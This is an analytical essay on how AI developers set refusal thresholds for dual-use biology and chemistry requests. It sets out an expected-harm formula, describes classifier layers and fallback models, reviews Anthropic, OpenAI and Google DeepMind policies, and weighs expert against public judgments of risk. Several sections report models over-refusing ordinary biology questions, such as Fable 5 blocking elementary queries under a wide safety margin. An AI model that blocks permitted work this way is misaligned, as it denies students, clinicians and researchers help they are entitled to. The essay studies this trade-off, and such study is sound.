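# Setting refusal thresholds for dangerous requests when experts and the public judge the risk differently

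## What a refusal threshold is and where judgment enters it

A refusal threshold is the level of estimated risk at which an AI system declines a request. Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, must set one wherever an answer could help someone do harm. Biology and chemistry are among the hardest subjects, because knowledge that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. A company that tolerates too much risk gives dangerous help to a few people, but one that tolerates too little turns away students, doctors and researchers, who probably send most of the questions.

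A company could base its refusal threshold on experts' estimates of the hazard, the public's view of which risks are worth bearing, or what the law forbids. These can conflict. A biosecurity specialist may judge that an answer adds almost nothing to what is in a textbook, while most of the public would rather no chatbot gave it, and the law may not address it. It helps to break the decision into parts before asking who is right, since one side may be arguing about how likely a harm is and the other about how much it matters.

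### The layers of refusal

Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on toxic components of snake venom. A question on either subject may be worded the same way whoever sends it.

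Several safeguards can apply to such a question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards of a model with strong hacking abilities, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of misuse. The same layers apply to biology. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, and those examples implicitly set the threshold. The model can also give a partial answer. For dual-use biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to explain a subject at a high level while withholding the detail a novice would need to misuse it.

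A classifier is a smaller automated system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can check only the question, before it reaches the model, or check the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic that checks the question and answer together in two stages. The first stage screens all traffic using little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The classifier gives each exchange a score, and engineers set the threshold by choosing the score at which it blocks. In some tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method starts with an acceptable refusal rate, which then determines how much dangerous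 content gets through.

A conversation can continue after a block. In Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, a blocked biology question goes to a less capable model. This arrangement is called a fallback.

Enforcement works on accounts instead of single requests. OpenAI combines automated and human review of suspicious biology activity, suspends accounts for misuse, and in egregious cases may notify the police. Users it flags as potentially high risk then face a more conservative boundary that covers more dual-use requests, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists other measures in its taxonomy of biology safeguards, including removing hazardous material from training data and verifying users' identities.

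Each layer can block a legitimate request (a false positive, or over-refusal) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports that Claude Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of pathogenic viruses. One user's experience is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that the threshold is inconsistent in practice and that a model can be stricter with the more elementary question.

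Companies do not always count these errors by what the user intended. Anthropic counts a false positive when its classifier flags content outside the written scope of what it means to block. Dual-use virology is inside that scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate work does not count as a false positive.

Because classifiers make mistakes, a company may also block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that with a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but accepted it in order to make the model's other abilities widely available.

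### The decision rule

The remaining term, uplift, is how much a model's help raises a person's chance of doing something, compared with using the other tools available. An answer that repeats what is in a library book gives little uplift, even if its subject is alarming.

With that in hand, the choice between answering and refusing can take a simple form. Let p be the chance that the person asking is malicious, u the added chance of harm if the system answers a malicious person, H the size of that harm, and B the value of the answer to a legitimate user. Answering then carries an expected harm of p·u·H and an expected benefit of (1−p)·B. The system should refuse when

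p·u·H > (1−p)·B

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(B + u·H) > B, so the cutoff is

p* = B / (B + u·H)

and the system refuses any request for which p is above p*. The threshold in this form is a probability of malice, and it falls as the harm grows relative to the benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that an answer is worth $10 to a legitimate user, that it raises a malicious user's chance of causing a disaster by one in a million, and that the disaster would do $10 billion of damage. Then B is 10 and u·H is 10,000. Each of the other two rows changes one judgment.

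| Invented case | B | u·H | Cutoff p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 10 | 10,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Experts cut u a hundredfold | 10 | 100 | about 9%, or 1 in 11 |
| Starting u, but the public weights the harm ten times more heavily | 10 | 100,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Every row describes the same request. If one in every hundred people who send it is malicious, the system should refuse under the starting estimates, answer under the experts' lower estimate of u, and refuse by a wide margin under the public's weighting. The formula uses only the product u·H, so an outsider who sees a lenient threshold cannot tell whether the company thinks the uplift is small or gives the harm little weight.

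If a weaker fallback model answers the requests that the main model refuses, a legitimate user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If the fallback supplies nine-tenths of the value and no uplift, the loss from blocking drops from 10 to 1, and the cutoff drops from about 0.1% to about 0.01%. A company with a good fallback can therefore justify a much stricter cutoff even if it doesn't think the hazard is any greater.

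Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses something close to p*. It recommends imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and choosing the best response to all of them, so that the choice works as a policy. It says some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. In the formula, a threshold of one in 1,000 means that u·H is about a thousand times B, as in the starting case above, and one in a million means about a million times. The document also allows a model to help with some tasks even if most of those asking mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. In those cases p* is above one half, which requires u·H to be smaller than B.

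Nobody measures these quantities directly for each message. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) have experts grade requests on five properties that correspond roughly to the terms of the rule. Two of these, how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much expertise the attack would otherwise take, together approximate u. The harm of the completed attack approximates H, and the benefit to defenders approximates B. The fifth, how often legitimate users make such requests, bears on both B and p. The experts had to ignore any purpose the user stated, because a malicious user can state any purpose. The framework covers hacking, where legitimate and hostile work overlap much as they do in biology. Linder and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to each organisation's tolerance for risk.

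### When malicious requests are rare

The rule treats p as known, but a classifier has to estimate it, and the estimate is weak because malicious requests are rare. In another invented case, 10 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It stops nine or ten malicious requests and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones, so a flagged request has roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious.

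The filter could still be worth having, depending on how much harm it prevents. On the starting estimates of the earlier example, 50,000 blocked answers cost legitimate users about 500,000 dollars, while stopping nine or ten malicious requests prevents about 95,000 dollars of expected harm, so the filter does more harm than it prevents. Under the public's tenfold weighting, it prevents about 950,000 dollars of harm and is worth having. Under the experts' lower estimate of u, it prevents less than 1,000 dollars of harm.

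Deployed classifiers can be far more selective than this one. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. At that rate, a million requests would produce 500 blocks, which would cost 5,000 dollars in the example. If the filter still caught 95% of the malicious requests, it would pay for itself on the starting estimates too. But most live traffic has nothing to do with biology, so working biologists are likely to be flagged at a higher rate. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) offers some support for this. In its tests of safeguards that read a model's internal activity, a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. It also states that, at a fixed rate of false blocking, more harmless traffic means more false blocks.

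Engineers have to settle this trade-off whether or not they write down a value for H. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they set the threshold for a detector of hacking requests at Google DeepMind. They minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false alarms over harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms in ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They say they chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to flag ordinary users, but found it acceptable to block some of the harmless security questions.

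The decision rule gives those weights a meaning. A filter that misses a share m of malicious requests and wrongly flags a share f of legitimate ones has an expected loss of p·m·u·H + (1−p)·f·B per request, where p is now the share of malicious requests in all traffic. Weighting f ten times as heavily as m therefore amounts to treating (1−p)·B as ten times p·u·H. In the invented example, the ratio of (1−p)·B to p·u·H is 100 to 1 on the starting estimates and 10 to 1 under the public's weighting. The low weight on look-alikes is harder to defend if they come from security professionals, or virologists in the biological case, who have much to gain from an answer.

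### Where experts, the public and the law come in

Experts can help most with estimating p and u, which depend on who seeks such weapons, what those people lack, and how much of it a model would supply. OpenAI says it worked with specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism to shape its account of how misuse might happen and its tests of what models can do. Experts can also estimate the physical size of H, in deaths or illness. But they do not always agree. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of hacking requests, started with 300 candidates and kept 150, all of which three experts could assign to the same category after discussion. Even the label "ambiguous" required all three to agree. Tests built this way may leave out the cases where a threshold is most open to dispute. Experts also make judgments that go beyond estimation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,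 a group of company leaders makes "expert recommendations" on safeguards, and the standard for release is that risks be "sufficiently minimized", which depends on how much risk one is willing to accept.

The term acceptable risk refers to that willingness, and this is where the public has its strongest claim to a say. Laboratory results can't determine how many delayed research projects would balance a small chance of an epidemic, so somebody has to weight H against B. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes one way of asking people, in which about 1,000 American adults voted on rules for a chatbot or proposed their own. General rules like these are still far from numerical weights. If nobody asks the public, the company sets the weights. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, drawing on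 the Wall Street Journal, describes executives at OpenAI making a judgment about B when they reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often, so as to avoid blocking health researchers.

The law mostly removes options before any weighing begins. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained the related model after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls. No estimate of p for a particular user could have restored access. Legal consequences can also be part of the weighing, since Anthropic lists legal harm to the company among the harms its model should consider.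 Where the law neither forbids nor requires an answer, the company still chooses the threshold.

### What the rule leaves out

Most of the people who would suffer from a biological attack are not the ones asking the questions, and they have not agreed to the risk. Anthropic's constitution lists consent among its considerations, but its example is a user who wants information that could harm only that user. Someone who holds that nobody may impose a risk of death on others without their agreement will not accept that enough small benefits to other users can justify the risk, and adjusting H does not address that objection.

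Because the rule uses totals, it also ignores who is harmed and who benefits. It gives the same result whether the harm falls on rich countries with good hospitals or on poor ones without them, and whether the benefit goes to a curious reader or, through a researcher, to patients who have no treatment. B is defined as the benefit to the person asking, so it probably understates the value of medical research. A calculation for single requests also misses harm that builds up over a series of them, a limit Linder and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework.

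There is also deep uncertainty, in which people have no agreed basis for assigning probabilities. The kinds of attack that matter most are so rare that no one can estimate p or u from past cases. OpenAI concedes that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get a biological weapon. When it released *ChatGPT agent*, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, it applied the safeguards for high biological and chemical capability while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a would-be attacker.

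The company can average over the disagreement, which favours caution. If the starting estimate and the hundredfold lower one seem equally likely, the average of u·H is 5,050 and the cutoff is about 0.2%, close to the cutoff under the higher estimate. But this calculation requires odds on which estimate is right, and experts may decline to give any. The company must then decide how cautious to be without them. That is a judgment about acceptable risk, even though it concerns p and u, which the rule is supposed to leave to experts.

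## How AI companies have drawn the line since 2025

In mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tightened their biology safeguards. Their newest models had become so capable that no company could confidently rule out that its model would meaningfully help a novice seeking a biological weapon. Since then, Anthropic has made the most visible changes to where it draws the line, and has explained most of them.

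### Novices and known weapons

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. The company also wanted practice at running the safeguards before they were required. It said it might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

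Anthropic aimed to block long, multi-step help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone could look up, though it admitted that the classifiers often blocked those too. It based this on advice from people with biosecurity experience at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and on a wider expert meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised. These experts advised that AI would add to the risk mostly by assisting with slow processes that require repeated exchanges, so a single answer would not bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

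Anthropic's staff turned this into rules by sorting uses of the model into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that might be permissible but were related to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. The company calls these rules the classifier's constitution, which is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. A language model then wrote examples of each group, and engineers trained the classifier on them. At first the classifier covered only biological weapons, and for chemistry Opus 4 still relied mainly on the refusals trained into the model.

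Anthropic's staff drew the 2025 line on the advice of specialists the company chose. Outsiders could see roughly what the line covered but not the estimates behind it, because Anthropic withheld details of its priority threats to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them.

### Almost all of biology, June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it drew a far broader line, routing most requests related to biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons questions was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, on a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells, models of Fable 5's class made better predictions than software built specifically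 for proteins. Anthropic took the result as a sign of both medical promise and risk.

By this time Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This is the 2025 novice threshold, slightly reworded. A model has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

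Guarding against trained attackers means refusing a much broader range of requests than guarding against novices. Novices need to be walked through a project, and a long series of questions about a known weapon is fairly easy to recognise. But the questions of a trained team can look like anyone else's, because the team needs help with particular research problems. Anthropic later made this argument itself, citing the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies said that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

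Anthropic's model declined to teach elementary biology because its classifier could not yet separate harmless questions from dangerous ones reliably enough, not because the company thought the subject was dangerous. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so it released early with a wide safety margin, even though this inconvenienced biology users. An expert's hazard estimate could not have settled whether to refuse those users' harmless questions or make everyone wait.

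The News International reported the refusals within a day in *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the launch documents, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered the switch as "sometimes comically" broad. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users reported sessions that stopped mid-task. These accounts are anecdotal. Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards of every kind, including those on hacking, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a rate across all traffic is weak evidence of how often biologists triggered them.

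### The August 2026 revision

On August 6, about five weeks after Fable 5 returned from its export-control suspension, Anthropic changed its refusal threshold for biology. Over the preceding weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, so that the classifier would not trigger on them, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still "generally" triggered on harmful content and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through.

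In Anthropic's tests, the new version produced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across the company's products. Anthropic expected users to notice the change mainly when they asked about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and said clinicians would also get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design to the list and recommends against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. The August announcement gives no separate figure for chemistry.

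A fall of 85% could come from a better classifier, which can release harmless questions and still catch as many dangerous ones, or from a more permissive setting of the same classifier, which also lets more dangerous ones through. Even a classifier that ignored 85% of its alarms at random would produce 85% fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says that its classifier became better at telling harmless from dual-use questions, and the rewriting and retraining make this plausible. Confirming it would require the rate of missed dangerous requests before and after the change, which the announcement does not give. The announcement also omits the share of biology questions that fell back at either date, who the outside experts were, how many took part, and whether they disagreed. A company has some reason to keep its miss rate from attackers, but without that rate outsiders have to trust the company that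 the loosening was safe.

It is also unclear what the 85% measures. In August Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. If that is right, and people kept asking the same mix of questions, every 100 fallbacks at launch became 15. The virology and toxicology questions that Anthropic still meant to redirect would be among those 15, so at least 85 of the original 100 were questions that the company was now content for Fable 5 to answer. But in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement for the next version, described the same change as 85% fewer triggers on "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". This narrower claim is compatible with a much smaller fall in fallbacks overall, if many of them came from researchers.

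Users' complaints probably contributed to the revision. Anthropic says on its help page that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards. However, it had already announced on launch day, before anyone had complained, that it would narrow them, so it is hard to say how much difference the complaints made. Complaints also come from users who wanted an answer, and nobody writes in to report that the model answered a question it should have declined.

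### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the line it had drawn in August when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a report on its pre-release tests, again puts it below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The safeguards on dual-use research therefore go beyond what the company's own thresholds require. Anthropic says it imposed them because the model was so advanced in biology, even though it had not concluded that the model could replace a leading specialist.

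The evidence for that conclusion was mixed. Anthropic asked specialists to work with the model on attack scenarios and rate its help from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search would supply) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated it on a par with consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No one gave it a 4. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant-disease specialists from those of teams with general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which seems to have made up for missing expertise. Anthropic nevertheless reached its conclusion because the model rarely had new ideas, had poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes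 that took expertise to catch.

Outsiders have questioned how firm such a judgment can be. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Fable 5.1 decision using public evidence, pointed out how heavily the decision depended on exercises with human participants. After the next release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was still below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He asked what result would have put a model over the threshold. No such result was named in advance, so experts who read the same scores can defend either answer. The people who make the decision also work for the company that wants to release the model.

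Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026, and the line stayed roughly where it was. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many biology queries still go to less capable models, with Opus 5 as the fallback. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced no new loosening for ordinary users and directed biomedical researchers to an expanded verification programme. Anthropic developed the programme in partnership with the US government, and in September only US organisations had access.

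Opus 5, the fallback model, may also block a question redirected to it. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the model has its own safeguards. In effect, Anthropic now restricts a broad range of questions on its best model, with trained attackers in mind, and a narrower range on the fallback model.

The gap in capability between the main model and the fallback has been widening. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks (not only biological ones), Opus 5 scored 29%, Fable 5.1 scored 53% and Fable 5.2 scored 75%. Anthropic had a newer Opus model by November but kept Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. A biologist whose question is redirected therefore probably loses more than in September, although the main model could presumably also give an attacker more help. Software developers who use Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up, so their blocked requests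 are simply refused. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says that biology has one of the lowest false-positive rates among its categories, under its own narrow definition of a false positive, but does not publish the rate.

### OpenAI: levels of capability and partial answers

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The framework covers severe harms, meaning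 those that would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cause economic losses of at least several hundred billion dollars.

The framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, a choice that matters more as time passes. If several companies' models can explain the same procedure, a refusal by one of them prevents very little. An estimate of uplift over today's tools would fall to reflect this, but an estimate against the 2021 baseline does not. The fixed date prevents companies from citing each other's laxity as a reason to relax, but it also means that the framework's "uplift" can exceed the difference a refusal would make.

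In June 2025 OpenAI said that it expected its next models to reach the High capability level in biology, and that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. A month later it took the same precautionary step with ChatGPT agent that Anthropic had taken with Opus 4. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Biosecurity specialists gave outside input, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute, which looked for weaknesses in the biology safeguards. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, OpenAI executives pushed in the other direction by warning staff against too many refusals.

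OpenAI also changed how its models respond to risky requests. It had previously trained them either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it switched to what it calls safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the method. Training penalizes answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious breaches. It rewards answers that stay within the policy for being helpful, whether they answer in full, answer in general terms, or decline and suggest something safer. The paper explains that intent is hard to judge in subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe even though a detailed one would help an attacker. In OpenAI's own comparisons, the new method made models both safer and more helpful than refusal training had, with the largest safety gain on dual-use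 questions. The remaining mistakes were also less severe.

In terms of the decision rule, the method relies less on estimating p, the chance that the user is malicious, and tries to reduce u, the help a malicious user would get. How much B falls with it depends on who is asking. A student who wants to know how a class of toxin affects the body loses little if the answer leaves out laboratory detail, but that detail may be all a toxicologist wanted. Anthropic's fallback distributes the loss differently, because a weaker model tries to answer the toxicologist in full if its own safeguards allow it.

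OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has since moved further towards judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and a model should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest signal of that intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI says more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A virologist's question can easily bring faithfulness to intent into conflict with harm minimisation. When the firm boundaries don't settle the conflict, the model now does more of the weighing, so a change in how it weighs the values could move the effective refusal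 threshold even if no one rewrites a rule.

### Google DeepMind: expected harm

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. Staff set them by identifying the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm and the least capability each would require. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to actors with low to medium resources would, in a set of reference scenarios, add to expected harm on a severe scale.

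| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | CB-2: a substitute for the few experts able to develop new weapons |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats | Critical: enabling experts to develop new threats, or doing the whole job unaided |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None in the 2025 version |

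Google's wording is the closest of these to the product u·H in the decision rule, because it covers both the amount of help and the harm that help would add. That makes it the most complete of the thresholds in principle, but someone still has to choose the reference scenarios and decide what counts as severe, and the wording includes no number for either.

Google tests its models at intervals, so it sets an alert threshold below each critical level to identify models that might reach that level before the next test. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the alert threshold for these weapons. It added safeguards as a precaution while it continued to study whether the model had reached the critical level. Under the framework, Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safeguards on a model that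 has reached a critical level are adequate for release. They base this decision on a safety case, a written argument by Google's staff that the remaining risk is acceptable.

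## The case for following expert estimates of hazard

The argument for letting experts set refusal thresholds grew out of earlier disputes over how governments should regulate hazards such as pesticides, power stations and toxic waste. Its supporters, whom critics often call technocrats, think regulators should act on the best available estimate of how many people a hazard will hurt and what it would cost to prevent that. They think public alarm is a poor guide to either.

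### What people already tolerate

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident records, rather than asking people, to estimate how much risk society accepts. He reasoned that the records should show this because societies reach an acceptable balance of benefit and risk through trial, error and correction. He also assumed that these preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies. From data on activities such as mining, driving and flying, he inferred that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when someone else imposes them. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, and people seemed to judge other dangers against the death rate from disease.

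Starr attached caveats to these numbers, which proved fragile. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found that accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities. For involuntary activities it rose with about the sixth power, but that curve had only three points left after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so no fixed ratio such as 1,000 could separate them. Otway and Cohen also questioned whether behaviour shows approval of the risk. Car travel had grown about sevenfold while real incomes grew about fourfold, so people may have driven more just because they could afford cars.

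The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains how US regulators use workers' behaviour to value safety. Labour-market studies found that workers who faced a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of a fatal accident earned about $61 more on average. A hundred thousand such workers would together receive $6.1 million for a risk expected to kill one of them, so regulators took $6.1 million as the value of preventing one death. The figures are now out of date, but the method is still used. Technocrats can answer the complaint that they ignore the public by saying that the value placed on safety comes from people's own choices, which experts only measure.

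### Alarm and the regulatory agenda

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court the following year, blamed public alarm for much of what was wrong with American regulation. Todd Zubler's 1994 review retells several of his cases. At a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million of cleanup raised the number of days a year children could safely eat the dirt from 70 to 245, though no child ate dirt there or was likely to. A rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life saved. One sewage rule would have saved one life every five years but caused two more cancer deaths every year, because it encouraged people to burn the waste.

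Breyer thought these failures made one another worse. People misjudge small risks and press Congress to act, and Congress passes strict but erratic laws. Because the science is uncertain, the regulators who apply those laws have to make assumptions that look arbitrary, so the public loses confidence and presses harder. He cited a 1990 comparison by science advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency. The public ranked industrial pollution of waterways as a high priority and worried little about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The agency's experts ranked them the other way round.

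Breyer doubted that better public education would help. He proposed that a small group of senior civil servants, with experience in several agencies and protection from political pressure, set priorities across the government. At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already argued in the book that a single body with published criteria would give Congress and voters a few clear policy choices to examine instead of a mass of separate decisions. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, an article on the politics of such reforms, concludes that most reform proposals conflict with democratic responsiveness, but also that policy will become more coherent only if agencies get the resources to control more of the agenda.

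The inconsistency Breyer described also appears in a much larger sample. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 American interventions and adjusted them to common definitions. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive one cost over $99 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per life-year for medical interventions, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. These medians do not describe American policy as a whole, because the sample contains whatever economists had chosen to study. But the gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that moving money from toxin control to medicine could save many lives at no extra cost. According to *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a briefing on health priorities, reallocation could double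 the number of life-years saved in the United States.

### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) attributed misplaced alarm to strong emotion, which he argued makes people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

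Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, raised the average offer only from about $104 to $221. The increase was 173% when he described the cancer plainly and 81% when he described it in gruesome terms. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that people are insensitive to probability than that emotion makes them more so.

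People are likely to make this error about biological weapons. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, observes that people often worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday risks. When they consider a question about a pathogen, they may picture the same epidemic whether an answer would raise its probability by one in a thousand or one in a billion, but the right refusal threshold is vastly different in the two cases.

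His remedy, developed in the books *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), is cost-benefit analysis by experts who are partly insulated from politics. Analysts have to write down the probability of the harm and the cost of preventing it, which frightened people tend to overlook. Sunstein (2001) had argued in an earlier essay, *The Laws of Fear*, that policy should mostly follow the actual risk rather than the perceived risk. Critics reply that such analysis can paralyse regulators or favour well-organised private groups, as Sunstein (2013) acknowledges in *If Misfearing Is the Problem, Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Solution?* The second criticism is stronger for AI, because the company that sells the model usually does the analysis.

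### Where to spend refusals

Under the technocratic view, a chatbot company can refuse only a limited number of requests, so it should refuse where doing so prevents the most harm for each dollar of benefit lost. Experts would sort requests into categories and estimate the harm prevented and the benefit lost for each. The figures below are invented and cover a year of refusing every request in the category.

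| Category of request | Loss to legitimate users | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary questions on alarming subjects | $2 million | 0.002 | $1 billion |
| Specialist laboratory problems | $4 million | 1 | $4 million |
| Sustained help with a known weapon | $10,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 |

At $6.1 million per death, the company should answer the elementary questions but refuse the specialist problems and the sustained help. Refusing the elementary questions would repeat the mistake of the New Hampshire clean-up. The specialist problems are a close call, because if new tests halved the estimated uplift, the cost per death prevented by refusing them would double to $8 million, and the company should then answer them.

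The same reasoning is an argument against trying to block the last few dangerous answers. Sunstein notes that people will pay far more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although the gain is identical. Zubler quotes a former White House budget official's complaint that regulators demand eliminating 95% of a risk when eliminating 90% would cost half as much. If a company keeps tightening its classifier until no dangerous answer gets through, the last rounds of tightening will probably account for most of the legitimate requests it blocks.

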